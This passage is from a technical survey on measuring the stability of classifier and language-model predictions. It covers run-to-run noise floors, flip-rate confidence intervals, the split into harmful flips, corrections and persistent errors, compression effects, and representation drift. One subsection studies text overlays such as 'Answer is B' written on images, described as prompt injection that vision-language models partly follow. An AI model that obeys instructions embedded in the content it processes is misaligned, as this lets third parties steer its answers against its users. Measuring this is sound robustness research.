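Replacing the 16-bit version of the smaller model with the 8-bit version in vLLM changed 51 of 2,400 decisions. Restarting the 8-bit version changed 5, so the excess is 46 decisions, or 1.92 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 2.50). Reporting only the 51 changes would have implied that compression caused all of them.

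One repeat isn't enough to measure the floor. Blagojevich and Sunderland started the 4-bit version of the larger model three times. One pair of runs differed on 4 decisions and the other two pairs differed on 22 each, so a single repeat could have understated the floor more than fivefold. They recommend reporting the largest difference between any two runs, giving the effect of the input change as a multiple of the floor, and stating which floor was used.

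Khan and Tiwari (2026), who cite this work in *Sirius-Tiamat*, measured the floor for Laya, a text classifier with 421 million parameters. None of 2,294 decisions changed when they changed the batch size and reversed the order of the inputs, so the floor was zero. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit calculation changed 21 decisions. They call their floor a lower bound because every run used the same processor and software.

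Subtraction needs more care when answers are random, because a perturbation can also change how consistent a model is. A fair calculation uses the disagreement between runs on each version of the input:

excess = D(original, altered) − ½ × [D(original, original) + D(altered, altered)],

where D is the probability that two separate runs give different answers. If the model answers A with probability a on the original and b on the altered version, and B otherwise, the formula reduces to (a − b)². It is zero only if the perturbation leaves the probabilities unchanged.

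Suppose the classifier outputs A with probability 0.9 on the original input and 0.6 on the altered version. A run on the original and a run on the altered version then disagree 42% of the time. Two runs on the original disagree 18% of the time and two runs on the altered version 48%, so the average floor is 33%. The excess is 9 percentage points, or 0.3², the square of the difference between the two probabilities. Subtracting only the original's floor can give a negative result. If a perturbation raises the probability of A from 0.7 to 0.95, runs on different versions disagree 32% of the time, which is less than the original's floor of 42%, although the perturbation had a clear effect.

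Figures from *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) show why the variation between runs on unchanged inputs should be reported alongside the effect of changing them. At temperature 0, the share of distinct replies rose from 0.24 to 0.57 for gpt-4o-mini when the researchers altered the prompts, and from 0.09 to 0.27 for llama3.1-8b. The Llama model therefore varied about as much with altered prompts as gpt-4o-mini did with unchanged ones.

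A permutation test checks whether such a difference could be due to chance. For each question, the investigator pools the answers to the original and the altered prompt, randomly shuffles them between the two prompts and recalculates the difference, thousands of times. If the real difference exceeds almost all of those produced by shuffling, chance is an unlikely explanation. *Compared to What?* (2026) applies a test of this kind, with 10,000 shuffles, to changes in medical prompts. It also compares each change with a harmless rewording, because an effect can exceed random variation yet be no larger than the effect of rewording the prompt.

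### How many draws a flip rate needs

If a random perturbation flips a prediction with probability p, the share of flips in n independent draws has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.1 and 20 draws, that is √(0.09/20), or 0.067. The expected number of flips is two, but the chance of seeing none is 0.9²⁰, or 12%.

No flips in 20 draws is therefore weak evidence of stability. At 95% confidence, the flip probability p could still be as high as about 14%, the solution to (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05. For larger numbers of draws n, this upper limit is approximately 3/n.

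| Draws | Standard error if p = 0.1 | Upper limit on p after no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 points | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.7 points | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 0.03% |

Khan and Tiwari use the same calculation when they note that 300 new items without a flip would put the flip rate below 1%. Two-sided intervals give slightly higher upper limits. For 0 flips in 2,400 decisions, Blagojevich and Sunderland report an upper limit of 0.15%, while 3/n gives 0.125%. The usual interval of two standard errors either side of the observed rate fails when no flips are observed, because the estimated standard error is then zero. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which Blagojevich and Sunderland use, and the Wilson interval, which Khan and Tiwari use, avoid this problem.

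Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, estimated a flip probability for each prediction. They drew 10,000 random perturbations per test point for two small datasets, one of iris flowers and one of radar signals. To check that 10,000 was enough, they repeated the procedure 20 times. The estimates from any two repetitions had a correlation above 0.999.

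The result is close to what the formula predicts. If the test points' true flip probabilities average about 10% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, two repetitions with 10,000 draws per point should correlate at about 0.999. With only 20 draws per point, the correlation should fall to about 0.7, and many points would change places in a ranking by stability.

Even when an estimate has converged, so that more draws wouldn't change it much, the simulated perturbations may not resemble real ones. When Scher and Trügler let the errors in different measurements of the iris flowers vary together, some of their estimates changed.

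They consider the method suitable only for inputs with few features, because a large input space would need too many samples. That is true of a search for rare failures, but the standard error of an estimated flip probability depends only on p and n. For the same p, ten thousand noisy copies of a photograph give as precise an estimate as ten thousand of a flower's four measurements. Deciding which perturbations are realistic is harder for photographs.

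### Resampling whole images or questions

These formulas assume independent draws, but the steps of one perturbation sequence are not independent. In Swingler's experiment, for instance, the black boxes accumulated from level to level. Even when each step starts again from the original picture, all the versions start from the same margin. If that margin is narrow, the prediction may flip on many versions, while for another picture it may never flip.

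In the first section's example, ten images have six altered versions each, and all six flips fall on one image, giving a flip rate of 10%. Treating the 60 comparisons as independent gives a standard error of 3.9 percentage points. This is too small, because the experiment found only one unstable image in ten, and another ten images might easily have included none or two.

The bootstrap takes this into account if it resamples whole images. The investigator draws ten times at random from the ten images, allowing repeats, keeps all six versions of each image drawn, and calculates the flip rate. After about 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. In this example, 35% of the resamples leave out the unstable image and give a rate of zero. The standard error is 9.5 percentage points, more than twice the first figure. Ten images are too few for a reliable interval,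 but the comparison shows how much using the wrong unit can understate the uncertainty.

For language models, the unit to resample is the question, together with all its rewordings and repeated runs. A comparison of two models should use the same resampled questions for both, as Blagojevich and Sunderland do, because much of the variation between questions then cancels out.

It is usually better to test more images than to draw more perturbations per image. Suppose the images' flip probabilities average 10%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The table shows the standard error of the average flip rate for three ways to allocate 1,000 runs.

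| Images | Draws per image | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 6.4 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.9 points |

Swingler's single draw per picture was therefore reasonable for average curves over 590 pictures. For one picture's curve, estimating a flip probability near 50% to within 10 points at each level would take about 100 complete sequences, each with new random boxes. Adding steps to one sequence would not make that estimate more precise.

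Resampling can't correct an unrepresentative set of items. Khan and Tiwari's switch to 16-bit calculation changed 0.2% of decisions on items like the classifier's training data, but 2.2% on questions from public benchmarks, where the classifier's confidence was often low. Blagojevich and Sunderland used the first 200 questions from each of twelve tasks, which gave small tasks the same weight as large ones. On their full question set, equal weighting alone raised the compressed versions' flip rates by 26% to 36%.

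### Retraining and patients' recommendations

Training a neural network usually starts from random numbers and presents the examples in random order. Two networks with the same design and data can therefore reach similar accuracy but classify individual cases differently.

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained models to predict the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack, using data from the GUSTO-I clinical trial and, separately, simulated patients. They trained each model 100 times and tested it on 10,000 patients. In one version of the experiment they changed only the random seed between trainings, and in the other they trained on a new sample of patients each time.

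Their empirical decision flip rate for a patient is the share of all pairs of trained models that give that patient different recommendations. Each model's recommendation depends on whether its predicted risk exceeds a threshold. If 6 of the 100 models disagree with the other 94, the rate is 11.4%. With two possible recommendations, the rate is highest when the models split evenly, at just over 50%.

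The table gives the average rate for simulated patients whose true risk was between 50% and 60%, close to the threshold of about 53%. The column headings give the number of patients in the training data.

| Model | New data, 500 | New seed only, 500 | New data, 5,000 | New seed only, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, deterministic training | 31.3% | 0% | 11.6% | 0% |
| Logistic regression, random training order | 28.5% | 6.2% | 14.2% | 13.4% |
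| Neural network, one hidden layer | 36.1% | 9.9% | 14.9% | 7.9% |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 40.4% | 8.3% | 17.3% | 11.1% |

When trained on 5,000 patients, all four models were about 74% accurate, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer one over another. Flip rates were close to zero for patients well away from the threshold.

Miller and Blume emphasize that neural networks are less stable than logistic regression. The table suggests that the training procedure also matters. With 5,000 training patients and only the seed changed, predictions from logistic regression with a random training order flipped more often than those from either neural network. Miller and Blume also describe the effect of the seed in neural networks as comparable to that of new training data. This is a fair description of the results with 5,000 patients, but with 500, new data caused several times as many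 flips as changing the seed.

In the heart attack data, the treatment threshold was a risk of about 7%. The neural networks' predictions varied most for high-risk patients, whose predicted risk stayed above the threshold anyway. For patients near the threshold, changing only the random seed could change the treatment recommendation.

Two networks trained the same way can disagree on many items and still have nearly the same flip rate under a perturbation. Khan and Tiwari trained Laya three times and applied the same compression methods to each copy. For the three methods they report, the standard deviation of the flip rate across the copies was 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points.

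### A protocol for repeated runs

1. Before the first run, fix the model version, the temperature, the software and the rule for extracting answers, and record the hardware and batch size.
2. Choose as many different images or questions as the budget allows, from the kind of material the classifier will meet in use. One to three draws per item are enough for an average. A claim about a single item needs hundreds.
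3. Run every original and every altered version at least three times. Mix the two kinds of run together, and spread the repeats over different days and server restarts. With 1,000 questions and one altered version of each, this takes 6,000 answers.
4. For random perturbations, use a new seed for each draw. In a cumulative sequence, start again from the original.
5. Calculate how often runs disagree on the original, on the altered version and between the two. Report all three rates, the excess, and the largest difference between any two runs on unchanged inputs.
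6. Resample whole items about 2,000 times to get confidence intervals. If there are no flips, report the upper limit that the number of items allows.
7. If the claim concerns a training method, train several networks with different seeds and report the flip rate of each.
8. Publish the answer to every item in every run, so that others can calculate a different measure without repeating the experiment.

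## Harmful flips, corrections and errors that never change

A classifier that gives every input the same answer never flips, but on ImageNet's 1,000 classes it would label only about one photograph in a thousand correctly. Stability should therefore be reported alongside accuracy.

Some failures don't show up even in the two figures together. A classifier can be accurate on ordinary inputs but keep its answer when a small change makes that answer wrong. Accuracy can also hold steady because new errors and corrections cancel out, as in *GUI-Perturbed*.

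### Changes that ought to cause a flip

Some small input changes alter the correct label. For example, a few extra pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, and a good classifier should then change its prediction too. The table compares three hypothetical classifiers for ten equally common classes.

| Classifier | Flips when the right answer stays the same | Flips when the right answer changes |
|---|---|---|
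| Always gives the same answer | 0% | 0% |
| Guesses at random each time | 90% | 90% |
| Is always right | 0% | 100% |

Only the two columns together separate the perfect classifier from the other two. Most stability tests fill in the first column alone.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, gave the missing flips their usual name, excessive invariance. To find examples, they trained an image classifier that can also run backwards. For each picture, it computes 1,000 class scores and many other numbers that it doesn't use to classify the picture. They combined one picture's scores with another's unused numbers and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second picture but had exactly the first picture's class scores, so a flip count, a top-5 distance and a rank correlation would all indicate perfect stability.

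This network's error on ordinary photographs was 29.5%, close to ResNet-18's. A gradient search produced nearly the same effect in a standard ResNet-152. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the effect to the usual training objective, which encourages a network to use enough of the picture to predict the label. Once the network can do this from a few reliable clues, using the rest of the picture improves the objective little.

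Training for stability can make a classifier more likely to keep its prediction when the correct answer has changed. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered handwritten digits to make people read them as different digits, while keeping each alteration within the limits that researchers use for attacks. They asked 40 people to label the results and compared those labels with the predictions of several networks. On digits with about 25 altered pixels, an undefended network agreed with the people in 80% of cases, and five networks designed to resist attacks agreed in 27% to 58%. When every pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the undefended network agreed in 51% of cases and the other five in 8% to 27%. The samples are small, since the second kind of alteration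 changed people's reading of only 37 of 100 digits.

One of the networks Tramèr and colleagues tested was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of the test digits when no pixel changed by more than 0.4. They altered 50 digits by hand within that limit, and the network's answers matched people's labels for 12% of the altered digits. The proof was sound, but it assumed that a change of that size never turns one digit into another.

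A single size limit can't separate harmless changes from meaningful ones. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered versions of a goldfinch photograph that are equally far from the original in pixel values. One has faint random noise, and the other has a pineapple in place of the bird. A network that ignores every change of that size will give the pineapple the same label as the goldfinch.

Current models also miss such changes. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), vision-language models counted correctly in only 17% of cases when an edit had altered a familiar subject, for example by giving a puma a fifth leg. About 75% of their answers were the familiar number. Zhou and colleagues tested a small Qwen model on 197 pairs of original and edited pictures from the same collection. It counted correctly on 138 originals and repeated its answer on 131 of their edited versions. Counting flips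 would put its stability at 95% on those 138 pairs, even though the correct answer had changed in every pair.

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, swapped a decisive word in programming problems, such as "max" for "min". In 54% of cases, the model's new program failed the tests for the original problem, which they count as a reaction to the change. The share of programs that adapted to the change is probably lower, because a program can also fail through an ordinary mistake. The models failed about 8% to 15% of the unaltered problems.

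### Five outcomes for each input

For perturbations that leave the right answer unchanged, *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts every input into one of five states. The last column is an invented example.

| State | Answer before | Answer after | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful flip, h | Right | Wrong | 5% |
| Correction, r | Wrong | Right | 5% |
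| Persistent error, s | Wrong | The same wrong answer | 16% |
| Changed error, w | Wrong | A different wrong answer | 4% |
| Retained correctness, k | Right | Right | 70% |

The answer changes in three of these states, so the label-change rate is

F = h + r + w.

The accuracy is h + k before the perturbation and r + k after it. Subtracting the second from the first removes k and leaves

accuracy drop = h − r.

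In the example, 5% + 5% + 4% = 14% of the answers change, but the accuracy drop is 5% − 5% = 0, so accuracy stays at 75%.

Changed errors, where one wrong label replaces another, raise the label-change rate without affecting accuracy. Persistent errors, where the wrong label stays the same, affect neither the label-change rate nor the accuracy drop. If a classifier always gives the same answer, all its errors are persistent and all its correct predictions stay correct.

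Publishing both accuracies and the label-change rate still doesn't determine the five shares. They add up to 100%, which together with the three published figures makes four equations for five unknowns. These three cases all have 75% accuracy before and after, and 14% changed answers:

| h | r | w | s | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 14% | 11% | 75% |
| 5% | 5% | 4% | 16% | 70% |
| 7% | 7% | 0% | 18% | 68% |

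In the first case, every correct prediction stays correct, while in the third, 7% of inputs change from correct to wrong. The problem disappears with only two classes, because a wrong prediction can only change to the correct one, so w is zero.

Papers group these changes differently. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a study of language models given altered French texts, counts all three kinds of change as prediction flips and reports harmful and helpful ones separately. For three Qwen3 models, 83% to 96% of the harmful flips were in the quarter of originally correct answers with the narrowest margins. For a fourth model, the share was 63% to 73%.

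### What separate totals leave open

Wei and colleagues applied the five states to 44 image classifiers. One test used 10,000 ImageNet photographs with nine types of digital corruption at two levels. Another used pictures displayed on a screen and photographed again under 54 combinations of lighting and camera settings. A third used prints photographed under 162 such combinations.

Harmful flips and corrections together made up 13.9% of cases under digital corruption. They made up 16.0% for the screen pictures and 32.3% for the prints under mild conditions (those where the classifiers' average accuracy stayed at 40% or more). These figures leave out changed errors, so the label-change rates are at least this high.

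Accuracy before and after a change gives a poor idea of how many harmful flips, corrections and errors that never change there are. If a classifier is right on 75% of images both before and after, harmful flips could be anywhere from 0%, if it is right on the same images both times, to 25%, if only 50% of images are classified correctly both times. Knowing the accuracy for each class narrows the range, but for digital corruption the sum of harmful flips and corrections was still uncertain by about 28 percentage points, twice the actual sum.

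Pairing each image's two predictions also makes the estimate of the accuracy drop more precise, because the same images tend to be easy or hard both times. Under digital corruption, pairing cut the standard error by about 40% compared with treating the two sets of predictions as independent. Under the most extreme physical conditions, where few predictions stayed the same, the reduction was less than 10%.

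Even all five totals together may not show which confident prediction failed. Suppose a program acts on any prediction with a probability of at least 0.8 and sends the rest to a person. It classifies two images of the same class before and after a perturbation. Before the perturbation, the probability of the right class is 0.9 for one image and 0.6 for the other. Afterwards, it is 0.6 for one and 0.2 for the other. With two possible classes, 0.2 for the right class means 0.8 for the wrong one. Wei and colleagues point out that either image could be the one that ended at 0.2.

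| | Image that started at 0.9 | Image that started at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| First history | Falls to 0.6: still right, but now goes to a person | Falls to 0.2: an unsure right answer becomes a confident error |
| Second history | Falls to 0.2: a confident right answer becomes a confident error | Stays at 0.6: still right, and still goes to a person |

Both histories have one harmful flip and one retained correct answer, and end with one confident error. Only the second history includes a failure on an image that the program had handled correctly without help. Someone with separate lists of the scores before and after, but no record of which scores belong to the same image, can't tell the two histories apart.

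Wei and colleagues worked out what the five totals establish. For correct answers that stay correct but lose confidence, the totals give the same limits as the number of images in each class that were classified correctly both times, because exchanging correct predictions with one another changes none of the totals. For confident correct answers that become confident errors, the totals narrowed the limits in 195 of 450 combinations of classifier and condition, but the exact number remained unknown in 301 of the 450. A file with both predictions for every image would give the exact number.

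Such a file also helps to decide which images to test next. Photographing prints and screens takes work, so Wei and colleagues tried to predict which correctly classified images would fail a physical test. They ranked the images by the average probability the classifier gave the right class over 18 digital corruptions, lowest first. The first 20% of the images included 67% of the failures under mild screen conditions and 45% under mild print conditions. When the images were ranked by confidence on the clean image instead, the first 20% included 58% and 36%. A random 20% of the images would include 20% of the failures on average.

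The benefit came from each image's own responses. When Wei and colleagues replaced each image's score with that of another image of the same class, the ranking was only slightly better than chance. The method requires 18 extra runs per image, and under extreme print conditions it was no better than guessing because nearly every image failed.

### Gains and losses that cancel in language models

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before each question and checked whether language models still answered correctly. They used ten such texts. Because answers vary between runs, they asked each question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it to estimate the probability of a correct answer in each case.

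Their instability measure is the average absolute change in that probability, minus an estimate of the noise floor. For a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the measure before that subtraction equals h + r, averaged over the added texts. The change in accuracy is r − h. Adding this change to the measure and halving the result therefore gives a rough estimate of the gains, and subtracting it from the measure and halving gives a rough estimate of the losses.

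| Model and test | Change in accuracy | Instability | Losses, about | Gains, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 0.0 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Mistral-Large-3, GPQA | −3.0 | 11.3 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | +8.5 | 13.6 | 2.6 | 11.1 |

Mistral-Large-3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were similarly unstable, but the added text mostly harmed one and mostly helped the other. An average can also hide severe losses on a few questions. On the worst-affected tenth of the GPQA questions, Mistral-Large-3's probability of a right answer fell by an average of 53 percentage points.

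The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, one model's changes were on average uncorrelated with another's, so a list of questions that are fragile for one model is of little use for another. A model's uncertainty about a question weakly predicted how much its result would change, but not in which direction.

A milder form of the constant-classifier objection applies here. GPT-4.1 had an instability of only 1.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, but it answered 3.8% of the questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues warn that such a model has little accuracy to lose. Their measure also doesn't count changes from one wrong answer to another, so a model could give a new wrong answer every time and still appear stable. The label-change rate would count these changes.

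### When the model changes and the input does not

The same breakdown applies when developers compress a model to make it cheaper to run. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared compressed language models with the originals. Accuracy stayed within 1% for most models, methods and tasks, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. The paper counts only harmful flips and corrections (h + r) as flips. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, including changed errors would raise its figures by 43%.

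One proposed explanation for the near-balance between gains and losses is that wrong answers tend to have narrower margins, so compression changes a larger share of them. In one compressed Llama-2 model, 5.0% of the right answers changed and 13.2% of the wrong ones. If the original model was right on 65% of the questions, harmful flips affected 3.3% of all questions and changes to wrong answers affected 4.6%. Even if half of those wrong answers became right, corrections would reach only 2.3%. Margins can therefore explain a small accuracy drop in this case, but not a complete balance.

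Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, tested image classifiers converted to 8-bit versions for phones and other devices. Here a flip is any change in the top prediction, h + r + w. The four conversions that kept accuracy within one percentage point of the original changed between 2.4% and 4.1% of decisions on 7,854 images. The highest figure, for a ResNet-50, was about 320 images. Of these, 114 were new errors, 102 were corrections, and the other 104 or so went from one wrong answer to another. By Dutta and colleagues' definition, the same conversion would have a flip rate of 2.8%. Much of the change also depended on the random choice of calibration images, since two conversions that differed only in that choice disagreed on 3.4% of decisions.

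### Which quantities need correct labels

| Quantity | Needs correct labels | Needs both predictions for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Label-change rate, h + r + w | No | Yes |
| Share of unchanged answers, s + k | No | Yes |
| Unchanged answers that lose their confidence | No | Yes |
| Accuracy drop, h − r | Yes | No |
| Each of the five states | Yes | Yes |
| Confident right answers that become confident errors | Yes | Yes |

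An investigator can detect excessive invariance only by knowing that an edit has changed the right answer. They also need the new label to check whether the model's new answer is correct.

The label-change rate limits the accuracy drop even when no correct labels are available. The accuracy drop, h − r, can't exceed the label-change rate, h + r + w, so a model that changes 2% of its answers on a set of inputs can lose at most 2 percentage points of accuracy on that set. This holds only if the input changes don't alter the correct answers.

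If the label-change rate is high enough to cause concern, h, r and w can be found by labelling only the changed answers. The unchanged answers don't affect the accuracy drop. In the example where 14% of answers change, 10,000 images would require 1,400 labels. Rane's ResNet-50 would require about 320 labels instead of 7,854.

A small, well-chosen set of inputs can also help detect changed decisions. Rane selected the 200 training images with the narrowest margins in the original model and compared its decisions on them with those of each converted version. At least one of these decisions changed in each of the 40 versions that flipped 0.5% or more of the main test images, and none changed in the 27 versions that flipped none. The check uses no labels, so it doesn't show whether a change is an improvement.

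None of these label-free checks can detect persistent errors. A model that repeats the same wrong answer on 16% of inputs has the same change counts as one that always gets those inputs right, so finding these errors requires labeling a sample of the unchanged answers.

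## Vision-language models that keep their answer while their representations move

A vision-language model can give the same answer to two versions of a picture even when its internal representations of them differ. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) measured changes in both the answers and the representations. They argue that counting changed answers is not enough to measure stability, because a model may keep its answer by luck.

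### Thirty versions of each picture

Wani and colleagues tested eight models from three families: Qwen3-VL (2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters), LLaVA-OneVision (0.5 and 7 billion) and Gemma-3 (4 and 12 billion). Most of the detailed results are for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on SEED-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures. Each of four runs used a different random set of 3,500 images, about 14,000 in all.

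The researchers ranked the answer options by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model gives each option. They took the highest-ranked option as the model's prediction, so the model did not have to write anything.

The 2-billion-parameter model was right on 61.7% of the unaltered pictures. The table shows how often each kind of change altered its answers. The shifts move a picture sideways by 4 to 16 pixels, and the pixels that leave on one side reappear on the other.

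| Change | Versions per picture | Trials that flip | Pictures that flip at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift | 8 | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Padding or cropping | 8 | 6.5% | 16.9% |
| Rescaling | 1 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Rescaling with padding | 2 | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | 2 | 12.2% | 16.6% |
| Text that names an answer | 3 | 19.2% | 23.9% |
| Random text | 3 | 6.4% | 8.6% |
| Empty text box | 3 | 4.3% | 4.4% |
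| All | 30 | 7.9% | 37.6% |

The last two columns are the instance flip rate and the image vulnerability from the first section. With 30 versions per picture, a flip rate of 7.9% means an average of 2.4 flips per picture. If those flips fell at random, about 92% of the pictures would have at least one. Only 37.6% did, so the flips are concentrated in a minority of pictures, which averaged about six each.

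Image vulnerability rises more when an added version differs more from the others. The three empty boxes flipped the answers for almost the same pictures, so the two figures are 4.3% and 4.4%. Rotating the other way flipped the answers for new pictures, and the figure rose from 12.2% to 16.6%. The 37.6% is therefore specific to this list of 30 versions.

The instance flip rate depends on the mix of changes. Shifts and crops make up 16 of the 30 versions and flip relatively few answers. If all eight kinds of change had equal weight, the rate would be 8.8% instead of 7.9%.

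### Right and wrong answers under a shift

On one set of about 3,500 pictures, the sideways shifts produced 27,944 trials. A correct answer became wrong in 694 of them, and a wrong answer became correct in 618. This left 76 fewer correct answers, so accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points, although more than 1,300 answers changed between right and wrong.

These counts leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, the "changed errors" in the five-state breakdown. A flip rate of 6.2% corresponds to about 1,730 flips, so about 420 of them must have been changed errors. Overall, the shifts changed 4% of the right answers and nearly 10% of the wrong ones, probably because the wrong answers had narrower margins.

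Rotation lowered accuracy more, turning 390 right answers wrong and 262 wrong answers right in 6,986 trials, a net loss of 1.8 percentage points. Some of these changes may have been justified, because turning a picture by 30 degrees can change the correct answer to a question about what is above or beside something. Wani and colleagues acknowledge this, and as a check they altered 100 pictures from another set in ways that cannot move objects. Blurring flipped 8.0% of the answers and JPEG compression 7.4%, while changes in brightness or contrast flipped at most 1.8%. With so few pictures, these rates are rough, but answers did flip even when the layout stayed the same.

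### Text that tells the model what to answer

The most disruptive change was writing a phrase such as "Answer is B" on the picture. The text doesn't change the correct answer, so by that criterion it is a perturbation. But it is also an instruction, and two controls suggest that the model responds to it as one. An empty box of the same size flipped 4.3% of the answers, a box of random characters 6.4%, and the readable instruction 19.2%. Most of the effect therefore comes from what the text means. Wani and colleagues describe it as prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model is asked to process.

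These overlays also differ from ordinary perturbations because each one shows the letter of an option the model had not chosen, so the change depends on the model's own answer. This makes the test closer to an adversarial one, although it does not search for the most damaging text.

The same choice affects the correctness counts. All the overlays name wrong options when the model was right at first, but one of the three usually names the right option when it was wrong. Overlays changed 881 answers from wrong to right and 685 from right to wrong. That difference is partly a result of this design and doesn't mean that writing on pictures helps.

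Wani and colleagues conclude that the model resists most overlays. This holds for its correct answers, of which only 10.7% flipped. For pictures it first got wrong, 22% of the trials became correct, which they compare with the 33% expected if the model always followed the overlay. The model may therefore have followed up to two-thirds of the overlays that named the right option. It seems to have followed the text mainly where the picture already partly supported the named answer.

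A study of ordinary stability should report the overlays separately. Without the overlays that name an answer, the instance flip rate over the remaining 27 versions would be about 6.7%.

### Larger models are not steadier

| Model | Accuracy | Flips with text naming an answer | Pictures that flip at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion | 61.7% | 19.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | 65.4% | 27.0% | 47.6% |
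| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 65.7% | 19.6% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 44.1% | 34.3% | 54.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 0.5 billion | 33.0% | 7.6% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 7 billion | 55.9% | 8.7% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-3, 4 billion | 47.0% | 20.3% | 47.1% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 53.0% | 31.6% | 67.1% |

On SEED-Bench, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model is more accurate than the 2-billion one but flips more often. The 8-billion model is slightly more accurate than the 4-billion one, but its flip rates are close to those of the smallest model. Stability on SEED-Bench therefore has no clear trend with model size in the Qwen family. On MMMU, a harder set of questions from many academic subjects, all three larger Qwen models flip more often than the smallest.

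The 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy of 44.1% is probably a product of the scoring method, as Wani and colleagues suggest, and they don't rely on it. The smallest LLaVA model has the lowest flip rates but is right only a third of the time. Part of its stability may come from a tendency to choose certain options whatever the picture shows.

Larger models might flip more under text overlays partly because they read better, but this can't fully explain the Gemma-3 results. The 12-billion-parameter model also flipped more than the 4-billion-parameter model under every change without text. For sideways shifts, the larger model's flip rate was 14.5%, compared with 9.7% for the smaller one. The evidence supports the claim that greater accuracy did not bring greater stability in these families. Wani and colleagues also suggest that larger models have sharper and more fragile decision boundaries,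 but flip counts alone can't establish this.

### How far the representation moves

A vision-language model turns a picture into lists of numbers, which a language model processes together with the question. Researchers call such lists, including the hidden state in the last layer, representations or embeddings. Representation drift is the change in these lists when the input is perturbed.

Wani and colleagues mainly measure drift by the cosine distance between the representations a and b of two versions:

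cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ is the length of the list. The distance is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

A distance of 0.18 is hard to interpret by itself, so the researchers compare it with the typical distance between unrelated pictures, which was 0.228 at one measuring point in the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model. Shifting a picture sideways moved the representation by 4.1% of this typical distance, and adding text that names an answer moved it by 77.7%. The table compares this model with the smaller Gemma model.

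| Change | Qwen 2B, drift | Qwen 2B, flips | Gemma 4B, drift | Gemma 4B, flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift | 4% | 6.2% | 10% | 9.7% |
| Padding or cropping | 5% | 6.5% | 11% | 10.2% |
| Rescaling | 5% | 7.9% | 8% | 7.1% |
| Rescaling with padding | 6% | 8.0% | 13% | 11.4% |
| Rotation | 9% | 12.2% | 20% | 17.3% |
| Text naming an answer | 78% | 19.2% | 18% | 20.3% |

Within each model, the changes that cause more drift also tend to cause more flips. Spearman's coefficient between the unrounded drift and the flip rate is 1 for the Qwen model and 0.94 for the Gemma model. With only six rows, these coefficients show little more than that stronger changes increase both drift and flips. The relation does not hold between the models. Text overlays flip about a fifth of the answers in both, although the relative drift is more than four times as large in the Qwen model.

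The 78% figure should also be interpreted cautiously. Wani and colleagues took readings at five points, two at the end of the prompt and three averaged over the answer's tokens. The 78% comes from one of the answer averages, for a prompt that lists the options but asks the model to answer in its own words. If the overlay led the model to write "B" instead of "a red car", that average could move a long way without any change in meaning. The researchers say that this reading includes such variation, and they base their conclusions on the others.

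At the end of the multiple-choice prompt, before the model has written anything, the average distance was 0.082 for the overlays and 0.005 for sideways shifts, so the overlays still caused about 16 times as much drift. No comparison with unrelated pictures is available for that point. The averages also include the trials in which the answer flipped, so they don't measure how far the representation moved when the answer stayed the same.

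Some of the movement is also appropriate, because a representation should reflect text added to the image. A model asked to describe a picture with "Answer is B" written across it should mention those words.

A second internal measure, Dirichlet energy, sums the squared differences between the representations of neighbouring image patches, so it rises when neighbouring patches become less alike. On average, rotation lowered it by 73 and overlays lowered it by 34, while shifts raised it by 10. Wani and colleagues report that trials with flips tend to show larger changes, but the difference is slight. For shifts, the average change was 15 among flips and 10 overall, with a standard deviation of nearly 70. For rotation, the change was smaller among flips. This measure would be of little use for identifying individual failures.

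### A margin that shrinks before the flip

The margin shows more directly how close an answer is to flipping. When the answer is a sequence, it helps to keep tracking the original answer and define the margin as its log-likelihood minus that of the strongest alternative. A margin of 3 means that the model assigns the original answer about 20 times the probability of that alternative. A negative margin means that the answer has flipped.

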